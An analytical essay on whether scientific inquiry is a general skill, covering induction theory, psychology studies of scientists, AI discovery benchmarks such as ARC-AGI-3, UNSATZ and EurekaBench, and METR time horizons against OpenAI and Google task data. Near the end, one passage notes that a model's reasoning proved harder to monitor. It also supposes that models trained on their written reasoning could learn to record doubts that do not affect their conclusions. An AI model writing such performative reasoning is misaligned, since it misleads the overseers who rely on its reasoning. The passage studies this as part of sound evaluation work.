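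Even controlled experiments require background beliefs. If a well-designed trial found that prayer heals patients, a believer might accept divine intervention as the explanation, while an atheist would look for a mistake in the trial.

Bayesian updating has a similar limit. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that all the swans on a lake are white, and the first one you see is white. How much more confident you should become depends on how likely you think you were to see a white swan first if some of the swans weren't white. If you put that chance at 20%, your confidence should rise to 83%. If you put it at 90%, your confidence should rise only to 53%. The formula doesn't supply this number, which has to come from knowledge of swans.

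Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, develops the view at book length and finds that thousands of years of attempts at a universal scheme of induction have produced no unequivocal success. McCaskey, in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, agrees that treating induction as a matter of form has caused trouble but disputes the history, holding that material theories like Norton's prevailed in antiquity and again from the Renaissance until the mid-1800s.

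A major objection to Norton's theory is that it leads to a regress. Chemists learned that elements are uniform by generalising from samples. According to Norton, that inference needed another fact to support it. That fact needed another, and so on.

Norton replies that tracing these facts back is what scientists do when they give reasons for their beliefs. The chain of reasons may end in plain facts of experience, and nobody has shown that the regress must be harmful. Someone who defends a universal rule by its past successes is worse off, since they need a second rule to infer the first from those successes, a third to defend the second, and so on forever. Norton admits that he does not know exactly how his own chains end, so he has shown only that the regress may be harmless. A test designer can leave the question open, because a test can start from facts that chemists already accept.

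Norton's theory also leaves more room for a general skill than his slogan suggests. He advises scientists to reduce the risk of a wrong inference by finding the fact it depends on and gathering evidence about that fact. This is good advice in any field. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can still ask whether wax is one substance or several.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result from the 1990s seems to rule out any general method of learning. Suppose a learner has three liquids, each of which turns test paper red or blue. The first two turn it red, and the learner has to predict which colour the third will turn it.

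| Third result | "Same again" predicts red | "The opposite" predicts blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Right | Wrong |
| Blue | Wrong | Right |

If the two possible results are equally likely, both rules are right 50% of the time, and so is any other rule. The same is true whatever the first two results are, so every rule averages 50% over all eight ways of labelling the liquids.

Ebtekar and colleagues generalise the example to n inputs and k possible labels. Once a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, k^(n−m) complete labellings still fit. For any unseen input, each possible label appears in exactly one in k of these labellings. In the example, n is 3, k is 2 and m is 2, so two labellings remain and each label appears in one of them. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help if every series of problems is equally likely, because the next problem is then independent of the earlier ones.

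In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who published the theorem, imagines two scientists with different ways of choosing a hypothesis. He concludes from the theorem that, without assumptions about the world, we have no basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to the theorem's assumption that all labellings are equally likely. This assumption means that the cases we have seen carry no information about the rest, so it is less neutral than it may look. The theorem then shows only that all methods are equally good in a world where learning is impossible.

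A little structure changes the result. Suppose each labelling in which all three liquids match is four times as likely as each of the others. After two red results, "same again" is now right 80% of the time and "the opposite" 20%.

Wolpert replies to such examples that anyone who assumes a structured world has to justify that assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify his own assumption too, and has not done so.

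They accept the weaker conclusion that any method working from data alone will do badly in some situation where another method does well. But they point out that many standard methods also take a set of assumptions about the problem as input. A statistician can use Bayesian updating in both chemistry and economics, with different assumptions in each. We can judge such a method by whether it does as well as possible if the assumptions are right.

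For example, a researcher who uses cross-validation holds back part of the data and chooses the model that best predicts that part. Wolpert's view implies that choosing the worst predictor is just as justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that, for a given set of models, learning theory gives us reason to prefer cross-validation.

This also improves on Norton's position. A procedure can be general even if its inputs are local, just as one soup recipe can work with different vegetables. Norton rejects all universal schemes, including the Bayesian one, because they need local facts to work.

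The theorem has reappeared in arguments about general AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites it to argue that a system that predicts protein folding and also folds laundry won't match a specialist at protein folding unless it develops specialised parts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied to similar criticism from Yann LeCun, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis accepted that the theorem constrains finite systems, but said that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

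Hassabis's distinction is good. The theorem averages over every possible world, most of which have no pattern, whereas proteins and laundry obey the same physics. One system might still do both jobs badly because it has limited computing power, or because training on one interferes with the other. The case for specialisation also relies on these reasons, which are stronger than the theorem.

### How scientists work on unfamiliar problems

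The philosophical arguments don't settle how much of their method scientists can use outside their own field. Psychologists have tested this by giving people a scientific problem and watching how they try to solve it.

In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, Klahr and Dunbar (1988) taught people to use an electronic device and then asked them to discover what an unfamiliar function did. In the first study, with 20 adults, some people searched their memory for a possible rule, while others ran experiments and generalised from the results. In the second study, people had to suggest hypotheses before they could experiment. Those who did not think of the right rule at that stage discovered it only by generalising from experiments.

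Klahr and Dunbar concluded that scientific reasoning is a search through two spaces, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two more spaces, one of ways to represent data and one of types of experiment. These models could apply to any science. But a person who searches memory for a hypothesis can find only what is there, so knowledge of the subject still matters.

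In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson (1999) compared how three groups approached a problem: four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists who had done little or no research on it, and 30 undergraduates. The problem was why people remember material better when they space out their practice, which memory researchers had not settled.

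Participants had to find out whether either of two theories explained the effect. One was that spaced practice links a memory to more varied surroundings, so at least one is likely to resemble those at the test. The other was that people forget information more slowly when it comes up at long intervals. They designed experiments on a computer by setting six variables, such as the number of repetitions and the delay before the test, and received simulated results.

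All ten psychologists mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. Among the students, 64% of those with higher mathematics scores mentioned them while designing at least one experiment, compared with only 6% of those with lower scores. More than a third of the students judged at least one theory by opinion alone, which none of the psychologists did. The psychologists were also better at telling real interactions between variables from noise.

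Only the memory researchers showed certain other skills. They were more likely to vary the type of memory test, because they knew that results often depend on it. They also chose practice intervals and test delays of similar lengths, which was necessary to test one of the theories properly.

Schunn and Anderson combined ten measures of general skills and three of skills specific to memory research. On the general skills, memory researchers and other psychologists were about equal and far ahead of the students. On the specific skills, the memory researchers were far ahead, and the other psychologists did no better than the students. Students with high mathematics scores were only slightly better at the general skills than other students, so reasoning ability alone probably doesn't explain the psychologists' lead.

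Groups of four and six people are too small to show that the psychologists' general skills were equal. The psychologists researched different topics, but all had experience of similar experiments, so the study does not show that the same skills would carry over to chemistry or history.

Schunn and Anderson also describe a 1983 study that is less encouraging about such distant fields, in which Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people how they would raise crop production in the Soviet Union. Like the Soviet specialists, political scientists who specialised in other regions began by working out what the problem was. Chemists approached it the same way undergraduates did. The chemists may have had the right skills but too little knowledge to use them, in which case a test on Soviet farming would have missed those skills.

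In a 1993 study by Schraagen, people designed an experiment to find out what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as specialists in the senses. The non-specialists' designs were logical, but practical problems made them unlikely to work.

### Which parts of inquiry are general?

The skills most likely to be general are ways of handling evidence, such as designing an experiment that can distinguish between two theories, keeping the experiment simple, telling an effect from noise, and basing a conclusion on the results. Asking which fact an inference depends on is probably another, though none of these studies tested it.

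Deciding what to put into the method depends more on the particular field. A researcher needs to know which things are likely to be uniform, which variables affect each other, what counts as a simple explanation, and which designs will work in practice. Graders need similar knowledge, and a sense of the field's current standards, to judge the researcher's choices.

Whether the ability to find a question worth asking is general remains open, because Schunn and Anderson did not test it either.

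A test could therefore capture part of a general method, but probably not by marking final answers alone. In Schunn and Anderson's simulation, all the memory researchers discovered that the theory about surroundings was wrong, but far fewer of the other psychologists and the students did. An evaluator who marked only that answer could easily have missed that the other psychologists were much better than the students at designing and interpreting experiments.

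## Can a test separate an AI system's skill at inquiry from its knowledge?

Schunn and Anderson could credit the social and developmental psychologists in their study with general skill because those psychologists knew little about memory research. If one of them designed a sound memory experiment, they probably hadn't copied it from something they had read. Evaluators can rarely draw the same inference about a language model, because developers train models on text from nearly every subject, including decades of published memory experiments. A model that produces a good design may have worked it out or recalled it.

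The debate over whether people's thinking skills transfer between subjects applies only partly to AI. A person who spends ten years on chemistry can't spend the same years on history, which is one reason schools care about transfer. A language model can learn a great deal about both, so it is much less likely than a person to lack the basic facts of a subject, though its developers still have to choose which skills to train hardest. Norton's argument that every inference depends on local facts applies more fully to AI, because it is about evidence rather than human minds.

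Some evaluators have responded with games and simulated systems that no model can have seen in training. Others still use real scientific problems but examine how the model reasoned about them.

### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it. They can build their own knowledge of the task into the system, or give the system unlimited practice. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, its score on one task is

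skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the part of the solution the system already contains before it starts. Experience is the new and relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system can't get from what it starts with and the simplest rule that fits its training examples. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. An overall score averages the results over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones.

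Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long, so an ordinary benchmark would rate them as equals. The first starts with 20 of those bits, receives 30 through practice and has to supply the other 50 itself, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second starts with 80 bits, receives 10 and has to supply 10, so it scores 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11.

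Chollet's measure relies on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does, and has the same weaknesses. But Chollet rejects a universal scale of intelligence. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which helps people do well at many sports. No human body is suited to life on Venus, however, and he thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. He would therefore test machines on tasks that humans can do and compare them with people who start from the same knowledge.

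Chollet chose what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people may have from birth, as that shared starting point. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, along with small numbers and simple geometry. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how much of a given solution a language model already contains. Chollet tries to avoid this problem in his own tests by using tasks on which acquired knowledge shouldn't help.

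### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The first of these tests, ARC-AGI-1, appeared with the 2019 paper. In each task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks and that the best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. People need about 30 seconds for a task in the first version and 300 in the second.

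The foundation now believes that AI companies' models were trained, intentionally or not, on tasks very similar to these. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)". The prompt contained only numbers and didn't say which colours they stood for, but the model matched 3 to green, as the ARC tasks do. Developers can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles for training, which may leave it little to work out during the test.

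ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the earlier grid puzzles with short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, and receives no instructions. It has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation also made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

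An AI system's score for each level is (h/a)², capped slightly above 1, where h is the number of actions a reference human player needs to finish the level and a is the number the system needs. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. At the test's release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%.

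People could raise that score without making the model a better learner. Researchers built a strategy by hand for certain public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

### What a score of 99.9% shows

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the result on the 55 private games that the foundation uses for commercial models, but only for one of two set-ups. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, where it scored 99.9%, the model also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condensed long conversations.

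Memory explains most of the gap. At the low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% with the extra memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that these settings tripled GPT-5.6's scores.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that the higher score depended on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. This is a good reason not to rank Astra against models that ran without such memory, but a weaker reason to doubt the score itself, because the human players also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the settings were not specific to this test.

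Astra also learned the games quickly. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median among the people who finished it, so it leaves out those who gave up or failed. The claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two of ten testers solved each one. Astra therefore probably needed far fewer actions than a typical member of the public would. But it cost more, at roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid testers about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

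These results contradict the foundation's claim, in its paper on the test, that AI models reason well only where they have extensive knowledge and a way to check their answers, whereas human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a subject. The claim about people was already doubtful, since the chemists who tried to plan Soviet farming did no better than undergraduates at defining the problem. Now that a model has learned dozens of unfamiliar games, the claim about models is also harder to defend, although the games let a player check its ideas by trying them.

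Training on similar games may still explain part of Astra's score. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many puzzle games were in its training data, and the score counts experience only from the first move of each game, so it omits the prior knowledge that Chollet's formula includes. Preparing for this format certainly helps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the foundation's own competition, where entrants build systems for the test, scored 72.56%. But Astra is a general-purpose model that also does well at mathematics and programming, so training on similar games can't fully explain its abilities.

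The foundation doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite goal. The games still test more of inquiry than MicroDYN, which gives test-takers their targets. In December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using its own memory features, so the test can no longer separate the best models in that set-up.

### A card game with a secret rule

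Scientists also have to decide when they have enough evidence to commit to a conclusion. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, tested models on this decision with the card game Eleusis. A secret rule determines which cards the game accepts. It may be as simple as "only red cards", or it may depend on the previous card. On each turn, the model plays one of the 12 cards in its hand and learns whether the game accepts it. The model also states its best guess at the rule and its confidence in that guess, and decides whether to submit it.

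A correct guess earns one point less for every turn the model waits, and a wrong guess loses two points. Guessing now rather than a turn later therefore gains one point if the guess is right and loses two if it is wrong, so the model should guess once its probability of being right exceeds 2/3.

The best average scores, out of a maximum of 30 that nobody could reach in practice, were 17.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models are now well out of date. Most of the models guessed too early, and when they reported 80% confidence they were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro, by contrast, rarely guessed wrong but waited 4.6 turns on average after it had found the rule, so its score alone understates how well it finds rules.

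Knowledge made a difference even here. Models did better on "only face cards" than on "only ace, two and three", although the two rules are equally complex when written as computer code. Face cards are a familiar category, so a model is likely to propose that rule sooner. A new combination of cards can rule out a memorised answer, but the player's existing concepts still determine which hypotheses it proposes first.

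### Buying experiments on a hidden system

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) brought the same idea closer to science. The benchmark generates artificial systems in settings such as ecology, chemical reactions and networks. An agent has a limited budget for experiments and has to build a mathematical model of each system. The equations are new, so the agent can't look them up or remember them.

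In one task, the agent is told that it can measure two populations, change the rate at which resources arrive, and spend 243 units on experiments. It isn't told that there are two hidden resources, or that each population feeds on one and depletes the one the other population needs. The populations compete only in this indirect way.

The agent might start by buying an ordinary run, which shows how the two populations rise and fall. If growth slows, the populations may be harming each other directly or running short of food. The agent can test this by suddenly adding to one population and watching the other. Direct competition would affect the other population at once, while competition for food would take time to show. The agent can also buy a longer run to look for slow depletion, or buy a reading of one hidden quantity at a time. If it asks for a third hidden quantity and gets nothing back,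 it knows there are only two.

The agent then writes its hypothesis as a short program, for example that a population grows by consuming a resource that arrives at a certain rate. The benchmark's software estimates the numbers in the program from the data and reports how well the program fits. The agent can revise the program, run more experiments and try again.

Finally, the benchmark compares the program's predictions with experiments the agent has never seen. These start from more extreme conditions, include new interventions and last up to ten times as long. The program passes if its average error on the worst group of tests is less than a tenth of the system's normal variation. GPT-6 Astra established that there were two hidden resources, compared one-resource and two-resource models as the data came in, and passed with an error of 0.091.

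DeepSeek v4.1 Flash shows what can go wrong. On an ecology task, it revised its program and reduced the error on its own data by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest supply of resources, the new program had one population, b, changing at the rate

−0.427b + 0.441b².

When b is below about 0.97, this is negative and the population shrinks. Above that, the population grows without limit. The agent's experiments at that setting had never gone above 0.97, so its data contained no sign of this growth. One more experiment with a larger population could have exposed the mistake.

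| Model | Systems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |

The differences among the last seven are small enough to be due to chance. Astra scored 60%, far below its score on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore master nearly every game of one kind and still fail often when the data are noisy and it has to write the rules as equations.

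Ji and colleagues also found that in 55% of the failures, the agent had enough data but hadn't thought of the right structure for the equations. When the software used data from the agent's own experiments to estimate the unknown numbers in the correct equations, those equations passed the hidden tests. Revealing the hidden quantities helped only to a limited extent. When four of the models repeated 18 tasks with everything measured, they passed 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 before.

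The benchmark also tested whether knowledge of one system helps with another that shares a mechanism. Agents that had a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without a correct program. On a control system that lacked the shared mechanism, having the correct program made no clear difference. Knowledge therefore helped when it was relevant to the new system, which fits the evidence from people.

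This test nearly separates skill at inquiry from memorised answers, but other knowledge still helps, since an agent that has read about predators and prey will think of hidden resources sooner. The setting also supplies the problem, so the test doesn't measure an agent's ability to find one.

### Problems from real science

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on real scientific problems. The team worked with specialists to choose 26 partly solved problems in six fields, including neuroscience, plasma physics and astrophysics. An agent gets some puzzling observations and a simulator or similar tool for experiments. The agent must submit a mechanism that explains the observations, both in words and as a program.

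A test set measures how accurately the program predicts. Two AI judges then decide which of 306 insights follow from the mechanisms. For a problem about Antarctic ice, for example, they check whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
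| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| Human scientists' published work | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the scientists but explained much less. An agent working on how worms search for food, for instance, adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the output matched, then presented the result as a mechanism. In a fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that an effect might come from the simulator's numerical settings but didn't run the experiment that would have shown whether it did.

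The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Geng and colleagues drew many of the insight questions from the scientists' own findings, which favours the scientists, and an agent gets no credit for an insight the questions don't cover. The agents also had only four hours per problem. When Fable 5.1 received the questions in advance, the contribution of insights to its overall score rose by 32.5 points on one problem and 15.8 on another. Some of its failure therefore came from not knowing what the specialists would find interesting. But specialists who read some of the work thought the AI judges had sometimes been too generous, which would make the real gap wider.

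A low score on EurekaBench doesn't show whether an agent lacked skill or knowledge. Even the strongest agents broke basic assumptions of the field on at least 10 of the 26 problems, and a lack of either could be the cause. A high score would be ambiguous too, because Geng and colleagues blocked the original papers during the test, but a model might already have been trained on them.

An evaluator could estimate how much knowledge adds to an agent's score by giving it the same problems in two forms. PhysGym, one of the rival benchmarks that Ji and colleagues list, presents physics problems with the variables either named or masked. If an agent solved 70% of the problems with names and 40% without, the names would have raised its score by 30 points. The 40% would better measure its skill at investigating something unfamiliar, although it would still partly reflect general knowledge of how physical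 systems behave.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge and reasoning with separate sets of questions, then examined how agents worked. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly involved following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, heating it and testing the colour of a flame, with a limited amount of liquid.

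Reasoning scores accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that the researchers' statistical model could explain. The task and its difficulty accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent phrased its actions, which may explain why the scaffold mattered so little here when Hardy and colleagues found that a model's lead often vanishes in another scaffold. The study also included only three AI models, so it is hard to separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences between them.

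Knowledge still mattered in planning chemical syntheses and identifying molecules from their spectra, where two of the three models largely lacked the facts they needed. Training on nearly every subject doesn't guarantee enough knowledge of each one.

To study the process, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the agents' records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mark how the steps depended on each other. On 25 records, its labels agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but did not design a test for it. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%, and checked one hypothesis with several independent tests in 7%.

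Not all of these numbers indicate failure. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, so the revision rate shouldn't be expected to approach 100%. Unused evidence was most common in the procedural tasks (82%), where much of the output may need no response, and least common in the tasks that called for hypotheses (60%). Scientists also leave evidence unused, and comparable figures for them would make these percentages easier to interpret.

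The three models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and stronger models now show some of the behaviour the study found lacking. In the ecology task, GPT-6 Astra compared rival explanations as evidence arrived, and the EurekaBench specialists saw agents reject mechanisms that contradicted the data. But Fable 5.1 showed the same kind of lapse when it doubted its simulator and didn't test that doubt, so newer models haven't eliminated the problem.

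### Should evaluators score the process or the outcome?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scores based on outcomes can't detect faulty reasoning, and that a poor process leaves the resulting knowledge unjustified. This is too strong for mathematics, because a proof contains its own justification. If every step holds, it doesn't matter whether the model reached the proof by careful testing or a lucky guess. OpenAI reported in September that Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart (the previous best figure was 240). That proof can be checked without knowing how the model found it, and so can the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

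Outcomes can also reveal faulty reasoning in empirical work if the test is demanding enough. DeepSeek's ecology program looked better than its predecessor on the data the agent had, but the hidden tests exposed its flaws without anyone reading the agent's reasoning. Repeating a task can also show, from outcomes alone, that an agent is unreliable. In the hardest chemistry tasks that Ríos-García and colleagues set, the chance that an agent would succeed in every one of four to six attempts was below 5%.

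The process of inquiry matters more when nobody can generate fresh tests, as with a new claim about a disease or an economy. A reader then has to judge the claim by the evidence behind it, including the controls and failed experiments. Process also matters when an evaluator wants to credit sound work that reached a wrong answer, as with the psychologists who designed good experiments but misjudged the theory.

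An agent's written reasoning is a less dependable guide than the experiments it runs. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. An agent that writes less will appear to consider fewer hypotheses, regardless of how many it considered. If developers trained models to score well on their written reasoning, the models might also learn to write down doubts and revisions that had no effect on their conclusions. An evaluator who scores the experiments can at least check whether the agent ran the experiment that could have disproved its hypothesis.

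## Which tests best predict how AI performs in real work?

Checking whether a test predicts how AI performs in real work requires measuring the real work too, which almost nobody did for a long time. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents finish tasks given to them by the companies' own researchers. Critics have compared these figures with the best-known forecast of how much work AI can do, a graph from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

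### Measuring tasks in human time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take only minutes to do a task that would take a person all day, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work.

People and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve to each model's results. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains that the horizon is where this curve crosses 50%. In a simple form, the curve is

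P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon, or the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

AI models' time horizons have grown very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

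The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the leading models had nearly saturated the revised set as well.

Witkin objects that METR timed too few people and that those people were not typical. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. If they all took twice as long as typical professionals would, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The objection therefore matters more for claims about what a model can do today than about the trend.

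Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, based partly on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program scores every task, none involve other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource efficiently.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from OpenAI's researchers. The length of each task was an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Agents had become more successful since January, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once.

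In November OpenAI published an update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses this data and a similar chart from Google to argue that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's data are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the task length at which OpenAI's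 agents reach 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate. The two OpenAI results for each month are enough to draw a rough version of METR's curve, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges of task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
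| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the four months usually quoted for METR's graph. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but the October figure happens to match Naam's. The 80% horizon may have grown so little because short tasks in real work often fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a request that omits something the researcher takes for granted.

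Part of the 33-fold gap may arise because the estimates assume different kinds of worker. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as ones a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, without the earlier conversations and familiarity with the code that real work usually draws on. Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for specialists and the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to about threefold. OpenAI's September account refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the right correction is unclear.

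The projections are another weak point. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles every five points. A model 15 points above the last one measured would be three doublings ahead, an eightfold increase. If a doubling took 7.5 points instead, the increase would be fourfold and the gap would be half as large.

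The companies' data also has problems. An AI system judged the outcomes in September, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. TechRadar notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people then have to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement. The data could also understate the improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents.

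METR doesn't claim that its time horizons carry over directly to ordinary jobs. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

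METR had given a similar warning two weeks earlier, in a separate report on Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that its measure covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

Naam is therefore right that a nine-hour horizon does not justify leaving an agent alone with nine hours of ordinary work. His evidence against METR's trend is weaker, because OpenAI's agents improved at a broadly similar rate at the 50% level.

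A single horizon also doesn't show how much performance varies between jobs. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems, which run finished models. The 35% figure is a better guide to whether an agent can launch training runs than any average over research tasks.

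### From passing tests to finished software

Even within one kind of work, success depends on who decides whether the work is finished. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers from three of the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists poor code quality and breaches of a project's conventions as reasons.

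Maintainers also judge inconsistently. METR showed them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had previously accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as half the human level. The finding that about half would fail already includes this correction.

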